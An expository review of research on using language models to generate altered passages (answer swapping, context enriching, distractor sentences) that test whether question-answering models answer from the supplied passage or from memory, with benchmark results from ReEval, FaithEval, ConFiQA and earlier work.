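# Using language models to generate adversarial test cases that reveal hallucination in open-book question answering

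## Open-book questions and answers the passage does not support

In open-book question answering, a language model receives a question and a passage of text and has to answer from the passage. In the closed-book version, it receives only the question and has to answer from memory, meaning what it retained from training. Papers often call the passage "evidence" or "context", and they call memory "parametric knowledge" because what a model retains is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares a system that can consult an outside collection of text to a student in an open-book exam, then tests how much a model can answer without such a collection.

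Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is open-book question answering preceded by a search. A retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them (*FaithEval*; Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024). This lets the model answer questions about events after its training and about private documents absent from its training data, but only if it bases its answers on the retrieved documents. *ReEval* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that better answers with retrieval do not show that it does, since the model may have known the answers already. *ReEval* therefore uses one language model to alter a passage, then checks whether the model being tested answers from the altered version. It calls a failure on this test a hallucination, a term that researchers use in two senses.

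### Against the world, or against the passage

In the first sense, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement, judged against facts about the world rather than against a passage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

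The second sense of hallucination concerns whether an answer agrees with the text the model received, whether or not that text is true. This agreement is usually called faithfulness, and Ming and colleagues call a failure of it "faithfulness hallucination". The distinction between faithfulness and truth goes back at least to work on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent the content of the source document, from "extrinsic" ones, which add content that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually wrong. Treating unsupported content as false would therefore have caused few errors with the summarisation systems of 2020.

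Later papers kept the two labels but changed their meanings. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, while Kalai and colleagues also use the term for conflicts with external reality. Because these definitions differ, "hallucination" from here on means an answer that the passage contradicts or does not support.

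An invented passage shows how far this definition can part from truth:

> The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in 1902, and trains still use it.

The real bridge opened in 1890. The rest of the passage is accurate.

| Question | Reply | Against the passage | Against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the bridge carry? | A railway | Faithful | True |
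| When did it open? | 1902 | Faithful | False |
| When did it open? | 1890 | Unfaithful | True |
| When did it open? | 1911 | Unfaithful | False |

The third row is awkward because its reply, 1890, is correct but still a hallucination under the definition just adopted. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model replies Paris. They class the reply as possibly factual but still hallucinated.

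Scoring by both standards at once does not work on an altered passage. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules that break an answer into claims and compare each claim *c* with a reference *R*. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if *R* does not support one of its claims (*R* ⊭ *c*). The factual-correctness rule flags it if *R* contradicts a claim (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*), or if a claim is specific enough to check and false. For ordinary quiz questions, where *R* is a list of correct answers, the rules differ mainly on true additions. For example, "a railway, on a bridge that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed" fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual-correctness rule. If *R* is instead the altered bridge passage, the factual-correctness rule flags 1902 because it is false, and flags the true date, 1890, because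 the passage contradicts it, so no date can pass. The factual-correctness rule therefore works only when the reference is true, a condition the faithfulness rule does not require.

The choice between factual correctness and faithfulness also changes results on ordinary data. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness, then asked seven language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of a labelling model with an answering model, the model's labels were closer to the human ones when the prompt described factual correctness than when it described faithfulness. They add that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarisation, where the output should stay with the evidence.

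Faithfulness also matters when the passage does not contain the answer. If the passage about the bridge left out the opening date, a faithful model would say so. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) counts a model's ability to abstain when the passage is irrelevant as part of its faithfulness, and scores this separately from the correctness of its answers.

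Models that answer well from memory do not always answer well from documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models of that year separately on keeping to a supplied document and on answering short factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth from memory and fourteenth from documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth from memory and second from documents. The percentage scores are not comparable across the two tests, because the document test also asks for long responses and the memory test for single facts. Still, such large differences in rank are hard to explain if both tests measure a single underlying ability.

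### Why a high score can come from memory

A fixed dataset of passages, questions and answers does not reliably test faithfulness, which is whether a model bases its answer on the passage. In an unaltered dataset, the passage usually agrees with facts about the world, so a model that ignores it and answers from memory usually gets the same mark as one that reads it. Yu and colleagues observe that most popular datasets draw on public text such as Wikipedia, which is also in the training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for this overlap between test material and training data.

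Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured the overlap for nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is entirely public. They searched that text, about 97 million web documents, for the answers to two standard question sets and used a language model to discard accidental matches. They found answers in a relevant context for 66.2% of the questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 70.9% of those from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia paragraphs.

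Models do not remember every answer that appears in their training text. The best of these models, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only about 23% of the overlapping SQuAD questions closed-book. Larger models retain more. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any passages, on questions from three datasets that require combining several facts. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 82%. On the dataset called QASC, GPT-5 scored 75% from the questions alone, and the correct documents added 18 points. A score of 80% on QASC would therefore be weak evidence that the model had used its documents. When they replaced the people, places and other entities in the questions and passages with unfamiliar ones, GPT-5's closed-book accuracy on HotpotQA, another of the datasets, fell from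 50% to 1.4%.

Familiarity with the passage itself may also help a model answer. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia's edit histories to collect later versions of passages from six datasets. They dropped every question that the model could answer without the passage, then sorted the rest by how closely the edited passage resembled the version in the training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 71.1% right where the resemblance was closest and 12.5% where it was nearly the weakest. Human readers showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the edits had simply made the questions harder to answer from the passages. The result for nanochat is similar but weaker. With the original SQuAD passage in the prompt, the best model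 answered 77.9% of the questions whose answers were in its training text and 73.7% of the others. Part of that gap could arise because questions about widely documented facts are easier.

How much this matters depends on the dataset and the model. When Wu and colleagues tested four OLMo models closed-book, the models answered 2% to 6% of the questions from the first version of SQuAD, so a good score on that dataset can depend little on remembered answers. On HotpotQA, the same models answered 3% to 9%, while GPT-5 answered 50% in tests by Liu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams selected questions and scored answers differently, but it suggests that the same dataset can test reading in a small model and mostly recall in a large one.

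One response is to filter out questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents reason over long case files, first put all 1,604 of its questions to three models with no file attached and discarded the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly. This makes it harder for models to earn marks from memory alone, but it also removes the questions on which memory and the passage could conflict. Those questions would show whether a model follows its memory or the passage.

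### Altering the passage

The alternative is to keep the question and change the passage. Suppose a model is given an accurate passage about the Forth Bridge and asked when the bridge opened. If it answers 1890, it may have read the date or remembered it. If the tester changes the date in the passage to 1902 and asks again, a model that relies on the passage will answer 1902, while one that relies on memory will still answer 1890. A person who had never heard of the bridge could easily answer from either version.

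An adversarial test case is an input that someone has altered so that a competent reader still succeeds but the model may fail. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) formalized this idea for reading tests. It defines an "adversary" as a function that takes a passage, a question and an answer (*p*, *q*, *a*) and returns a new triple (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). The new triple must be valid, meaning that a human would judge *a*′ the correct answer to *q*′ given *p*′, and it must be close to the original.

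In Jia and Liang's best-known example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph supports John Elway. They added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system under test changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Sentences like this cut the average score for overlap with the correct answer from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen systems of the time. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attributed much of that drop to ordinary mistakes, because they kept the worst result from up to five versions of each question.

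They also noted a difference from adversarial examples in image recognition, where the idea began. Image models are oversensitive, because a change too faint to see can make them label the same picture differently. The reading systems they tested were overly stable and didn't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. A model that still answers 1890 after the date in the passage has changed is also overly stable.

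Jia and Liang built their distracting sentences with hand-written rules and paid workers to correct the grammar. In ReEval, Yu and colleagues used a language model instead. This generator model starts from a seed case, which is an existing question with its passage and answer, and either replaces the answer in the passage or adds related material around it. They then score the replies of a tested model, which can be the generator model itself or a different one.

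### From a wrong answer to a failure to use the passage

The method relies on Yu and colleagues' claim that a model that faithfully follows the passage "should be immune to these perturbations". By this reasoning, a drop in accuracy means that the model was not following the passage. Applied to a single case, the argument requires five premises to get from the observation that the answer did not match the altered passage to the conclusion that the model fails to use what it receives.

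1. **The model answered the seed case correctly.** With the accurate passage in the prompt, the tested model replied 1890. Had it failed already at that stage, the later error would tell nothing about the alteration.

2. **The altered passage fixes one right reply.** A careful reader of the new text arrives at 1902 and at no other date. Ming and colleagues split this into an "if" condition, that the passage supports the new answer, and an "only-if" condition, that it supports no alternative.

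3. **The task required the model to answer from the passage.** The reply 1890 is a mistake only if the questioner wanted the date according to the text, and researchers disagree about when a model should assume so. Ming and colleagues write the requirement into the prompt, which tells the model to use only the information in the passage.

4. **The grader can recognise that reply.** The grader is whatever compares the model's output with the expected answer, usually a string-matching program or another language model. It has to accept "1902" and "it opened in 1902" alike, and it should not give credit to a reply that mentions 1902 in order to reject it.

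5. **The wrong answer came from a failure to use the passage.** The model replied 1890 because it skipped or misread the altered date. A model that registered the new date, judged it to be an error and replied with the real one would produce the same output by a different route.

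## Replacing the answer in the passage

Answer swapping changes the answer wherever it appears in the passage and leaves the question unchanged. One passage takes a minute to edit by hand, but thousands require a program that can choose a false answer, insert it everywhere and keep the text coherent. How the program does this greatly affects the results. In tests from 2024, one model gave the altered passage's answer 88% of the time and another 12%.

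### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the replacement with entity substitution. Their program keeps only questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person, place, organisation, date or number, that off-the-shelf software can recognise. It then replaces the answer with another entity wherever it appears in the passage. In their first example, a passage about the First World War describes the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. The program replaces Germany with Taiwan, so the right answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" becomes Taiwan, but the model still answers Germany.

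They usually drew the replacement at random from the dataset's other answers of the same type. For comparison, they also tried other names for the same thing (Simon Peter for Saint Peter), more and less famous people, and entities of the wrong type (the United Nations for Saint Peter).

Most of their tests used T5, a Google language model that they trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured how often it fell back on the original answer:

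*M* = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

Here *o* is the share of replies that give the original answer and *s* the share that give the substitute. Longpre and colleagues call *M* the memorisation ratio. It excludes replies that give neither answer. If 20% of replies give the original and 50% the substitute, *M* is 20/70, or about 29%.

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the Natural Questions training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. It also rose with model size, from under 15% on training questions for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

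T5's reliance on memory may have come from its training rather than an inability to read the altered passages. Its ordinary training used retrieved passages, some of which lacked the answer, and a model can learn from this that answering from memory is more reliable. When Longpre and colleagues trained it only on passages that contained the answer, it almost stopped answering from memory. Adding altered passages to the training data had a similar effect, and cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

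The researchers read 40 of the replies that matched neither answer, and nearly half gave an answer that appeared nowhere in the passage. One passage was altered so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", but the model replied "the oiled bird". But five of the 40 gave a different answer that the passage also supported. In one passage, Abby graduated from "Canberra" and earned a master's degree from Georgia State. Asked where Abby went to college, the model reasonably answered Georgia State.

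Another weakness of plain replacement is that it changes only the strings it matches. If a passage about a woman becomes one about a man, every later "she" remains, as does any nickname or abbreviation. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) still used this approach to make 99,094 cases, and lists the unchanged pronouns and abbreviations among its limitations. One of its questions asks which city David Soul comes from. Replacing Chicago with Amritsar throughout the passage makes the actor's birthplace "Amritsar, Illinois" and turns the Chicago White Sox baseball team into the Amritsar White Sox.

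A person can still work out that the expected answer is Amritsar, but the passage now contains signs of tampering that could make a model less likely to rely on it. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, but warns that damaged grammar alone can lower scores.

The answer must also be a recognisable entity, which rules out many questions. Ju and colleagues started with 174,640 questions and dropped 48,412 (28%) because the software could not match the answer to an entity. Many of those answers were descriptive phrases, common nouns, or a simple yes or no.

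### How ReEval rewrites a passage

Yu and colleagues used a language model both to choose a false answer and to rewrite the passage, so their method, ReEval, can handle short answers of any kind. They first released it in 2023 as AutoDebug. The generator was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The questions came from Natural Questions and from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, here from June 2022 to November 2023. After removing duplicates, very short passages and answers longer than five words, they had 7,189 candidates from Natural Questions and 1,380 from RealtimeQA.

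One of their cases asks when Athens emerged as the wealthiest Greek city-state. ReEval turns it into a test case in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the question with the original passage, which dates the rise of Athens to the late 6th century BCE, and an instruction to output only the answer. If it answers correctly, the question and passage become a seed case.
2. ChatGPT receives the question and the correct answer, and has to supply a wrong answer that is short and of the same type. The new answer is the early 4th century BCE.
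3. ChatGPT receives the passage, the old date and the new date, and has to rewrite the passage with the new date in every place where the old one stood.
4. The tested model receives the question with the rewritten passage. The correct reply is now the early 4th century BCE.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the passage because string matching can leave the changed sentences inconsistent with the surrounding text, for instance through mismatched pronouns and aliases. Their prompt does not mention pronouns or aliases, however, so ChatGPT had to fix them without being told to.

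ChatGPT also attempted the questions closed-book, but answer swapping does not use the result, because a model that has memorized the 6th-century date still needs the passage to find the new one. The result matters for context enriching, where the answer stays the same and a model could produce it from memory alone.

ReEval produced 3,539 answer-swapping cases from Natural Questions and 1,000 from RealtimeQA. It did not filter them by whether ChatGPT could answer the question closed-book, so only some of the altered passages contradict an answer that ChatGPT remembered. The rest are closer to a plain reading exercise. The context-enriching sets, which include only questions that ChatGPT failed closed-book, give a rough idea of the proportions. They contain 2,211 questions from Natural Questions and 814 from RealtimeQA. If both methods started from the same seed cases, ChatGPT failed about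 60% of the Natural Questions seeds and about 80% of the RealtimeQA seeds closed-book.

### Scores on the swapped passages

An exact-match grader would reject "Athens emerged in the early 4th century BCE" because of the extra words. Yu and colleagues therefore added an entailment model, a small model that checks whether one text follows from another. It marks a reply correct if the question plus the reply entails the question plus the expected answer. On the Natural Questions cases, GPT-4 scored 54% by exact match but 81% by entailment.

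They also report F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, but some of the F1 figures for Natural Questions are wrong. Three of them repeat an exact-match score from another column. One is lower than the exact-match score for the same test, which is impossible because every exact match has full overlap. The entailment score for that test looks doubtful too, but it is for a different prompt from the one reported here.

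The table gives normalised accuracy by entailment, which counts only cases the tested model had answered correctly before the passage changed. The prompts were zero-shot, so they contained no worked examples. PaLM is a Google model, and Alpaca-7B is a small open model from Stanford.

| Tested model (2023) | Natural Questions | RealtimeQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.73% | 90.88% |
| PaLM | 80.13% | 75.03% |
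| ChatGPT | 77.31% | 84.38% |
| Alpaca-7B | 71.68% | 79.74% |

Every model would score 100% on this measure if the alteration had no effect, so GPT-4 lost about 15 points on Natural Questions and 9 on RealtimeQA. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are mostly less affected by the alteration, although PaLM did worse than Alpaca-7B on RealtimeQA. The other three models did better on RealtimeQA than on Natural Questions. This is weak evidence that conflicts with memory cause some of the errors, because ChatGPT, at least, remembered fewer of the RealtimeQA answers. The evidence is weak because the passages also differ between the two datasets.

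Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. On Natural Questions, PaLM improved to 83.38%, but ChatGPT fell to 65.33%.

Some of the errors seem to come from poor reading. With worked examples in the prompt, Alpaca-7B scored 64% when the answer was in the first third of the passage and 51% when it was in the last third. Errors caused by a conflict with memory should not depend on where the answer is. The larger models showed no significant difference by position.

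Individual errors can be hard to classify. One question asks for the baby elephant's name in *The Jungle Book*, and the altered passage calls him Dumbo, the son of Hathi and Winifred. GPT-4 answered "Hathi". It may have picked the father's name by mistake, or it may have partly recalled the original answer, since the baby elephant in Disney's film is Hathi Jr. The accuracy figures do not separate these explanations. They also include faulty test cases. Human annotators judged that about 9% of a sample of altered passages did not support the new answer. If GPT-4 failed on all such cases, they could account for more than half of its losses on Natural Questions.

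The wording of ReEval's prompt is another reason for caution. The prompt describes the passage as providing "background knowledge" but does not tell the model to prefer the passage to what it already knows, so a reply with the true date breaks no explicit instruction. PaLM's version even allowed the model to ignore a passage that was irrelevant to the answer.

### Minimal edits and whole passages

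In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) specify what ReEval's rewriting prompt left to ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first sorts the answer into one of five entity types and then proposes a different answer of the same type. They then prompt the model to change the passage as little as possible while making it clearly support the new answer. The model must replace the old answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, leave everything else unchanged, and explain its changes in a sentence or two.

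They aim to train small models to imitate a larger one, so they favour cases in which the larger model gives the new answer and the altered passage makes that answer more predictable. This filter is sensible for training, but in a test it would tend to remove the failures that the tester wants to find.

A minimal edit makes the old and new passages easier to compare, because they differ only in the answer and the words tied to it. But the new passage can be grammatical and still implausible. Fixing "Amritsar, Illinois" would mean changing the state too, and then perhaps the baseball team. Each further change makes the new passage more plausible but less like the old one.

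Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, avoided the problem by having a language model write the whole false passage. Ming and colleagues say this produces more coherent passages than word-level editing. Models were highly receptive to these passages, even when the passages contradicted what the models had memorized. Yu and colleagues point out that the questions were also machine-generated, from simple subject-relation-object facts. They argue that varied, real questions better show how models behave in use.

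Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, combined the two approaches in a benchmark called ConFiQA. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose well-known subjects so that models would remember the true answers. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, about 100 words long, and then a program replaced the relevant entity with another of the same type. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 cases:

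- In the single-hop set, the question depends on one fact, and that fact is false in the passage. Kyiv, for example, lies in South America.
- In the multi-hop set, the question depends on a chain of two to four facts, of which one is false. One question asks for the currency of the country that the film *Gully Boy* comes from. The passage moves the film from India to the United States but describes American currency correctly, so the expected answer is the US dollar.
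- In the multi-conflict set, every fact in the chain is false. The footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American citizen, and the head of state of the United States becomes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

A multi-hop case tests reasoning as well as copying. To answer the question about *Gully Boy*, the model has to treat the false country as correct and use it in the next step.

The program also replaces aliases and different forms of each name, but it makes mistakes. The altered film description includes the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the program matched the word "in" to India's country code. Another passage credits the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer but later praises "Williams' music".

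Six of the eight models tested gave the passage's answer less than half the time in every set. The table shows the scores of two of these six, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and of Llama 2 7B, which followed the passages most often.

| Tested model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.6% | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

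GPT-4o gave the original, true answer in 56.7% of the single-hop cases. Bi and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tends to decline as models become larger and their training more refined, but say this needs further testing. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar trend with T5. In ReEval, however, GPT-4 was the most faithful model, and Alpaca-7B, which is about the size of Llama 2 7B, was usually the least faithful.

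The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. ConFiQA deliberately uses famous facts, which larger models are more likely to know, while many of ReEval's seed cases concern facts that ChatGPT could not recall. The altered passages in ConFiQA therefore contradict more of what a larger model knows, while in ReEval a larger model can benefit from its better reading comprehension.

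Grading probably explains another part. ConFiQA counts a reply as faithful only if it gives the passage's answer without negating it and without also giving the original answer. ReEval told models to output only the answer, so they had little room to comment. In ConFiQA, exact-match scores were close to zero, so the models almost always wrote more than the bare answer. When Llama 3 8B was given a passage that credited *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura and asked who wrote it, the model replied that the book "was written by J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura". This reply counts as unfaithful, even though the model could only have got Nakamura's name from the passage.

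Replies that mention both answers may be common. Bi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions passages altered in the style of Longpre and colleagues, with a looser rule that did not exclude such replies. The substitute answer appeared in 60.7% of replies and the original in 69.5%. These add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the replies contained both. A reply that reports the passage's claim and then corrects it can pass under this rule, but would not count as faithful under ConFiQA's stricter one.

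### A false passage that models accept and one that they reject

The contrast is sharpest within FaithEval, the benchmark by Ming and colleagues. Its counterfactual task starts from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage attributes this to magnetism in the wood, citing centuries of supposed observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

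Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false passage in the prompt, it chose the option that the passage supports only 47.5% of the time. People who answered a sample of the same questions from the passages got 95% right. Because FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to the passage, unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation for the low score than for the errors in ReEval.

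Another part of FaithEval produced nearly the opposite result. Ming and colleagues took passages from ten open-book datasets and had GPT-4o edit each one to support a fabricated answer. They mainly wanted to test whether models shown the original and edited passages together would notice the conflict. As a control, they also presented each passage alone. Most models did about as well with the edited passage as with the original. Cohere's Command R scored 88% on the edited passages and 81% on the originals.

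Most of these models could evidently answer from a fabricated passage, so GPT-4o's 47.5% probably doesn't reflect a general inability to use false passages. Something about the science task made models less likely to follow the text, and the two tasks differ in several ways that could explain this.

The most obvious difference is how often the models could give the true answers without a passage. The science questions concern general principles, and nearly half of the models answered over 90% of them correctly this way. The questions in the other ten datasets, according to Ming and colleagues, can't be answered without a specific passage. Closed-book tests on SQuAD and HotpotQA have shown that models memorize some of those answers too, but a model will often have no memorized answer that conflicts with the fabricated one.

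Earlier experiments support this explanation. T5's memorisation ratio was far higher on questions from its training set than on questions with unfamiliar answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) tested a system that reads many passages for each question, using questions whose answers did not appear in its training data. The system usually gave the answer that most of its passages supported. When every relevant passage was altered, it gave the new answer 68% of the time and never gave the original, but when only a quarter were altered, it gave the original 67% of the time.

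The answer format also differs. The science task lists the true answer among the options, so a model answering from memory only has to recognize it. The control uses open questions, and the true answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model answering from memory has to recall it.

Another factor is the plausibility of the substitute answer. A reader has little reason to doubt a passage that changes the name of a character in a novel, but a passage that says wood is magnetic contradicts everyday experience. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with an entity of another kind, such as a person or place, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. On unfamiliar questions it seldom did so, even when the substitute was absurd. This suggests that implausibility matters mainly when the model has memorized an answer it can give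 instead.

Poor writing is a less likely cause. If models rejected passages because of clumsy edits, they should have accepted the science passages more readily, since GPT-4o wrote those from scratch as coherent texts. Xie and colleagues also used whole machine-written passages, and their models were receptive to them. Coherence may make models more likely to accept a false passage, but GPT-4o still did not accept a coherent passage's claim that wood floats because it is magnetic.

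These results date from 2024 or earlier, and the two datasets from 2026 do not provide newer results for frontier models. Ju and colleagues tested no models on Faithfulness-QA, and Kehelella and Dutta used the older T5 and Qwen2.5 families. The FaithEval tasks also do not show how much each difference contributes, because familiarity, answer format and plausibility all change together. One way to separate them would be to keep the science passages and remove the answer options. If GPT-4o then followed the passages much more often, the answer options would explain a good part of its low score. If it still answered from memory about half the time, familiarity and plausibility would be more likely explanations.

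## Adding material while keeping the answer

A tester can also leave the answer alone and change the text around it. Memory and the passage then support the same answer, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from memory. The model may instead have taken it from the added text or missed the relevant sentence. ReEval uses a language model to add the material, but the idea is older. Jia and Liang's AddSent procedure produced their sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV.

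### Sentences that resemble the question

AddSent writes a sentence that answers a slightly different question. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
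2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the grammar. Three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

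The program tries each surviving version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the system's worst answer. This lowered the average score of the sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. When Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, the average was about 47, so roughly a quarter of the drop came from having several attempts at each question. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a single random sentence.

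The errors suggest that the systems were matching words. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the system's answer came from the added sentence. Systems also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly after the sentence was added shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions that the added sentence caused it to get wrong.

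Their second procedure, AddAny, starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time, without requiring the text to make sense. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever lowers the system's expected score most. Calculating that score requires the probabilities that the system assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question.

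On four systems, AddSent lowered the average score from 75.7 to 31.3, and AddAny lowered it to 6.7. When AddAny's search could use only common words, the average was 46.1, so much of the drop came from using words from the question. Jia and Liang read 100 of the failures and found no gibberish that contradicted the real answer, but they did not test people on these passages. AddAny shows how badly a system can fail on text built to defeat it, but users are unlikely to supply such text.

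### Learning to skip the added sentence

AddSent always puts its sentence last and always uses the same fake answers, and a system can learn both patterns. When Jia and Liang retrained one system on passages with such sentences, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then moved the sentence to the beginning of the passage and changed the fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers.

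Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the two habits separately on a stronger system. After training on AddSent, the system scored 79.55 when the distracting sentence came last and 51.96 when it came first. When they then trained it with distracting sentences in random positions and fake answers drawn from the rest of the dataset, it scored about 77 in both cases. Position was the more important clue, since a system trained with the old fixed fake answers lost only about 4 points when the test used new ones.

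A test with a recognisable layout stops measuring how well the tested model reads the passage once similar cases enter that model's training data. A language model can hide the layout by working the added material into the passage, as in ReEval.

### How ReEval enriches a passage

Yu and colleagues call their version context enriching. ChatGPT again serves as the generator model, and the method has five steps:

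1. ChatGPT attempts each question with and without the original passage. A question becomes a seed case only if ChatGPT answers it correctly open-book and incorrectly closed-book.
2. ChatGPT picks out the sentence in the passage that supports the answer.
3. A search program retrieves three related passages from different Wikipedia pages. It does this twice, using first the question and then the original passage as the search query, so each question leads to two enriched passages.
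4. ChatGPT condenses the three retrieved passages into one.
5. ChatGPT merges the supporting sentence into the condensed passage, with an instruction to keep the words of the answer.

"Enriching" is a slightly misleading name, because ChatGPT does not receive the rest of the original passage in the last step. The result is one original sentence surrounded by new text. In a case about how much of the Earth's surface is water, the new text includes percentages for glaciers, lakes, salt water and fresh water. The instruction only requires ChatGPT to keep the words of the answer, so a merged passage can also support a second answer.

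With context enriching, unlike answer swapping, a remembered answer is still correct, so the first step drops questions that ChatGPT can answer from memory. But this filter does not test what other models remember. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered about 36% of the Natural Questions cases closed-book, compared with 21% for PaLM. Even ChatGPT answered 22%, although it had failed all of these questions in the first step, when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT may therefore come partly from memory.

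The table gives zero-shot normalised accuracy on the 2,211 Natural Questions cases and 814 RealtimeQA cases, graded by entailment as before.

| Tested model (2023) | Natural Questions | RealtimeQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.55% | 80.18% |
| PaLM | 75.70% | 91.43% |
| ChatGPT | 61.78% | 72.73% |
| Alpaca-7B | 56.48% | 77.87% |

Seven of these eight scores are lower than the same model's score on swapped passages. The exception is PaLM on RealtimeQA, which scored only 75.03% with swapped passages. PaLM's prompt allowed it to ignore an irrelevant passage, so it may have rejected some of the swapped answers rather than misread them. Enriched passages normally contain no false answer to reject.

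### Scoring two passages together

Context enriching has the lower scores, but much of the difference comes from the scoring rather than the difficulty of the test. A question counts as correct only if the model answers correctly from both enriched passages. For the Natural Questions tests with worked examples in the prompt, Yu and colleagues also report each passage separately. The figures below include every case, whether or not the model had answered the original correctly.

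| Tested model | Swapped passage | Enriched, search by question | Enriched, search by passage | Both enriched passages correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.01% | 80.69% | 83.31% | 73.04% |
| PaLM | 78.41% | 73.45% | 78.11% | 66.53% |
| ChatGPT | 65.33% | 67.89% | 67.03% | 51.15% |
| Alpaca-7B | 57.30% | 60.65% | 62.87% | 47.40% |

Individually, the enriched passages were about as easy as the swapped ones for GPT-4, and slightly easier for ChatGPT and Alpaca-7B. Only PaLM did worse on both. The comparison is imperfect because the swapped set also contains questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, but it gives little reason to think that an individual enriched passage is harder to read than a swapped one.

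GPT-4 failed on about 19% of one kind of enriched passage and 17% of the other. It failed on at least one of the two for 27% of questions, so it failed on both for about 9% of questions and on exactly one for about 18%. In two thirds of the questions that counted as wrong, GPT-4 had answered correctly from one of the passages.

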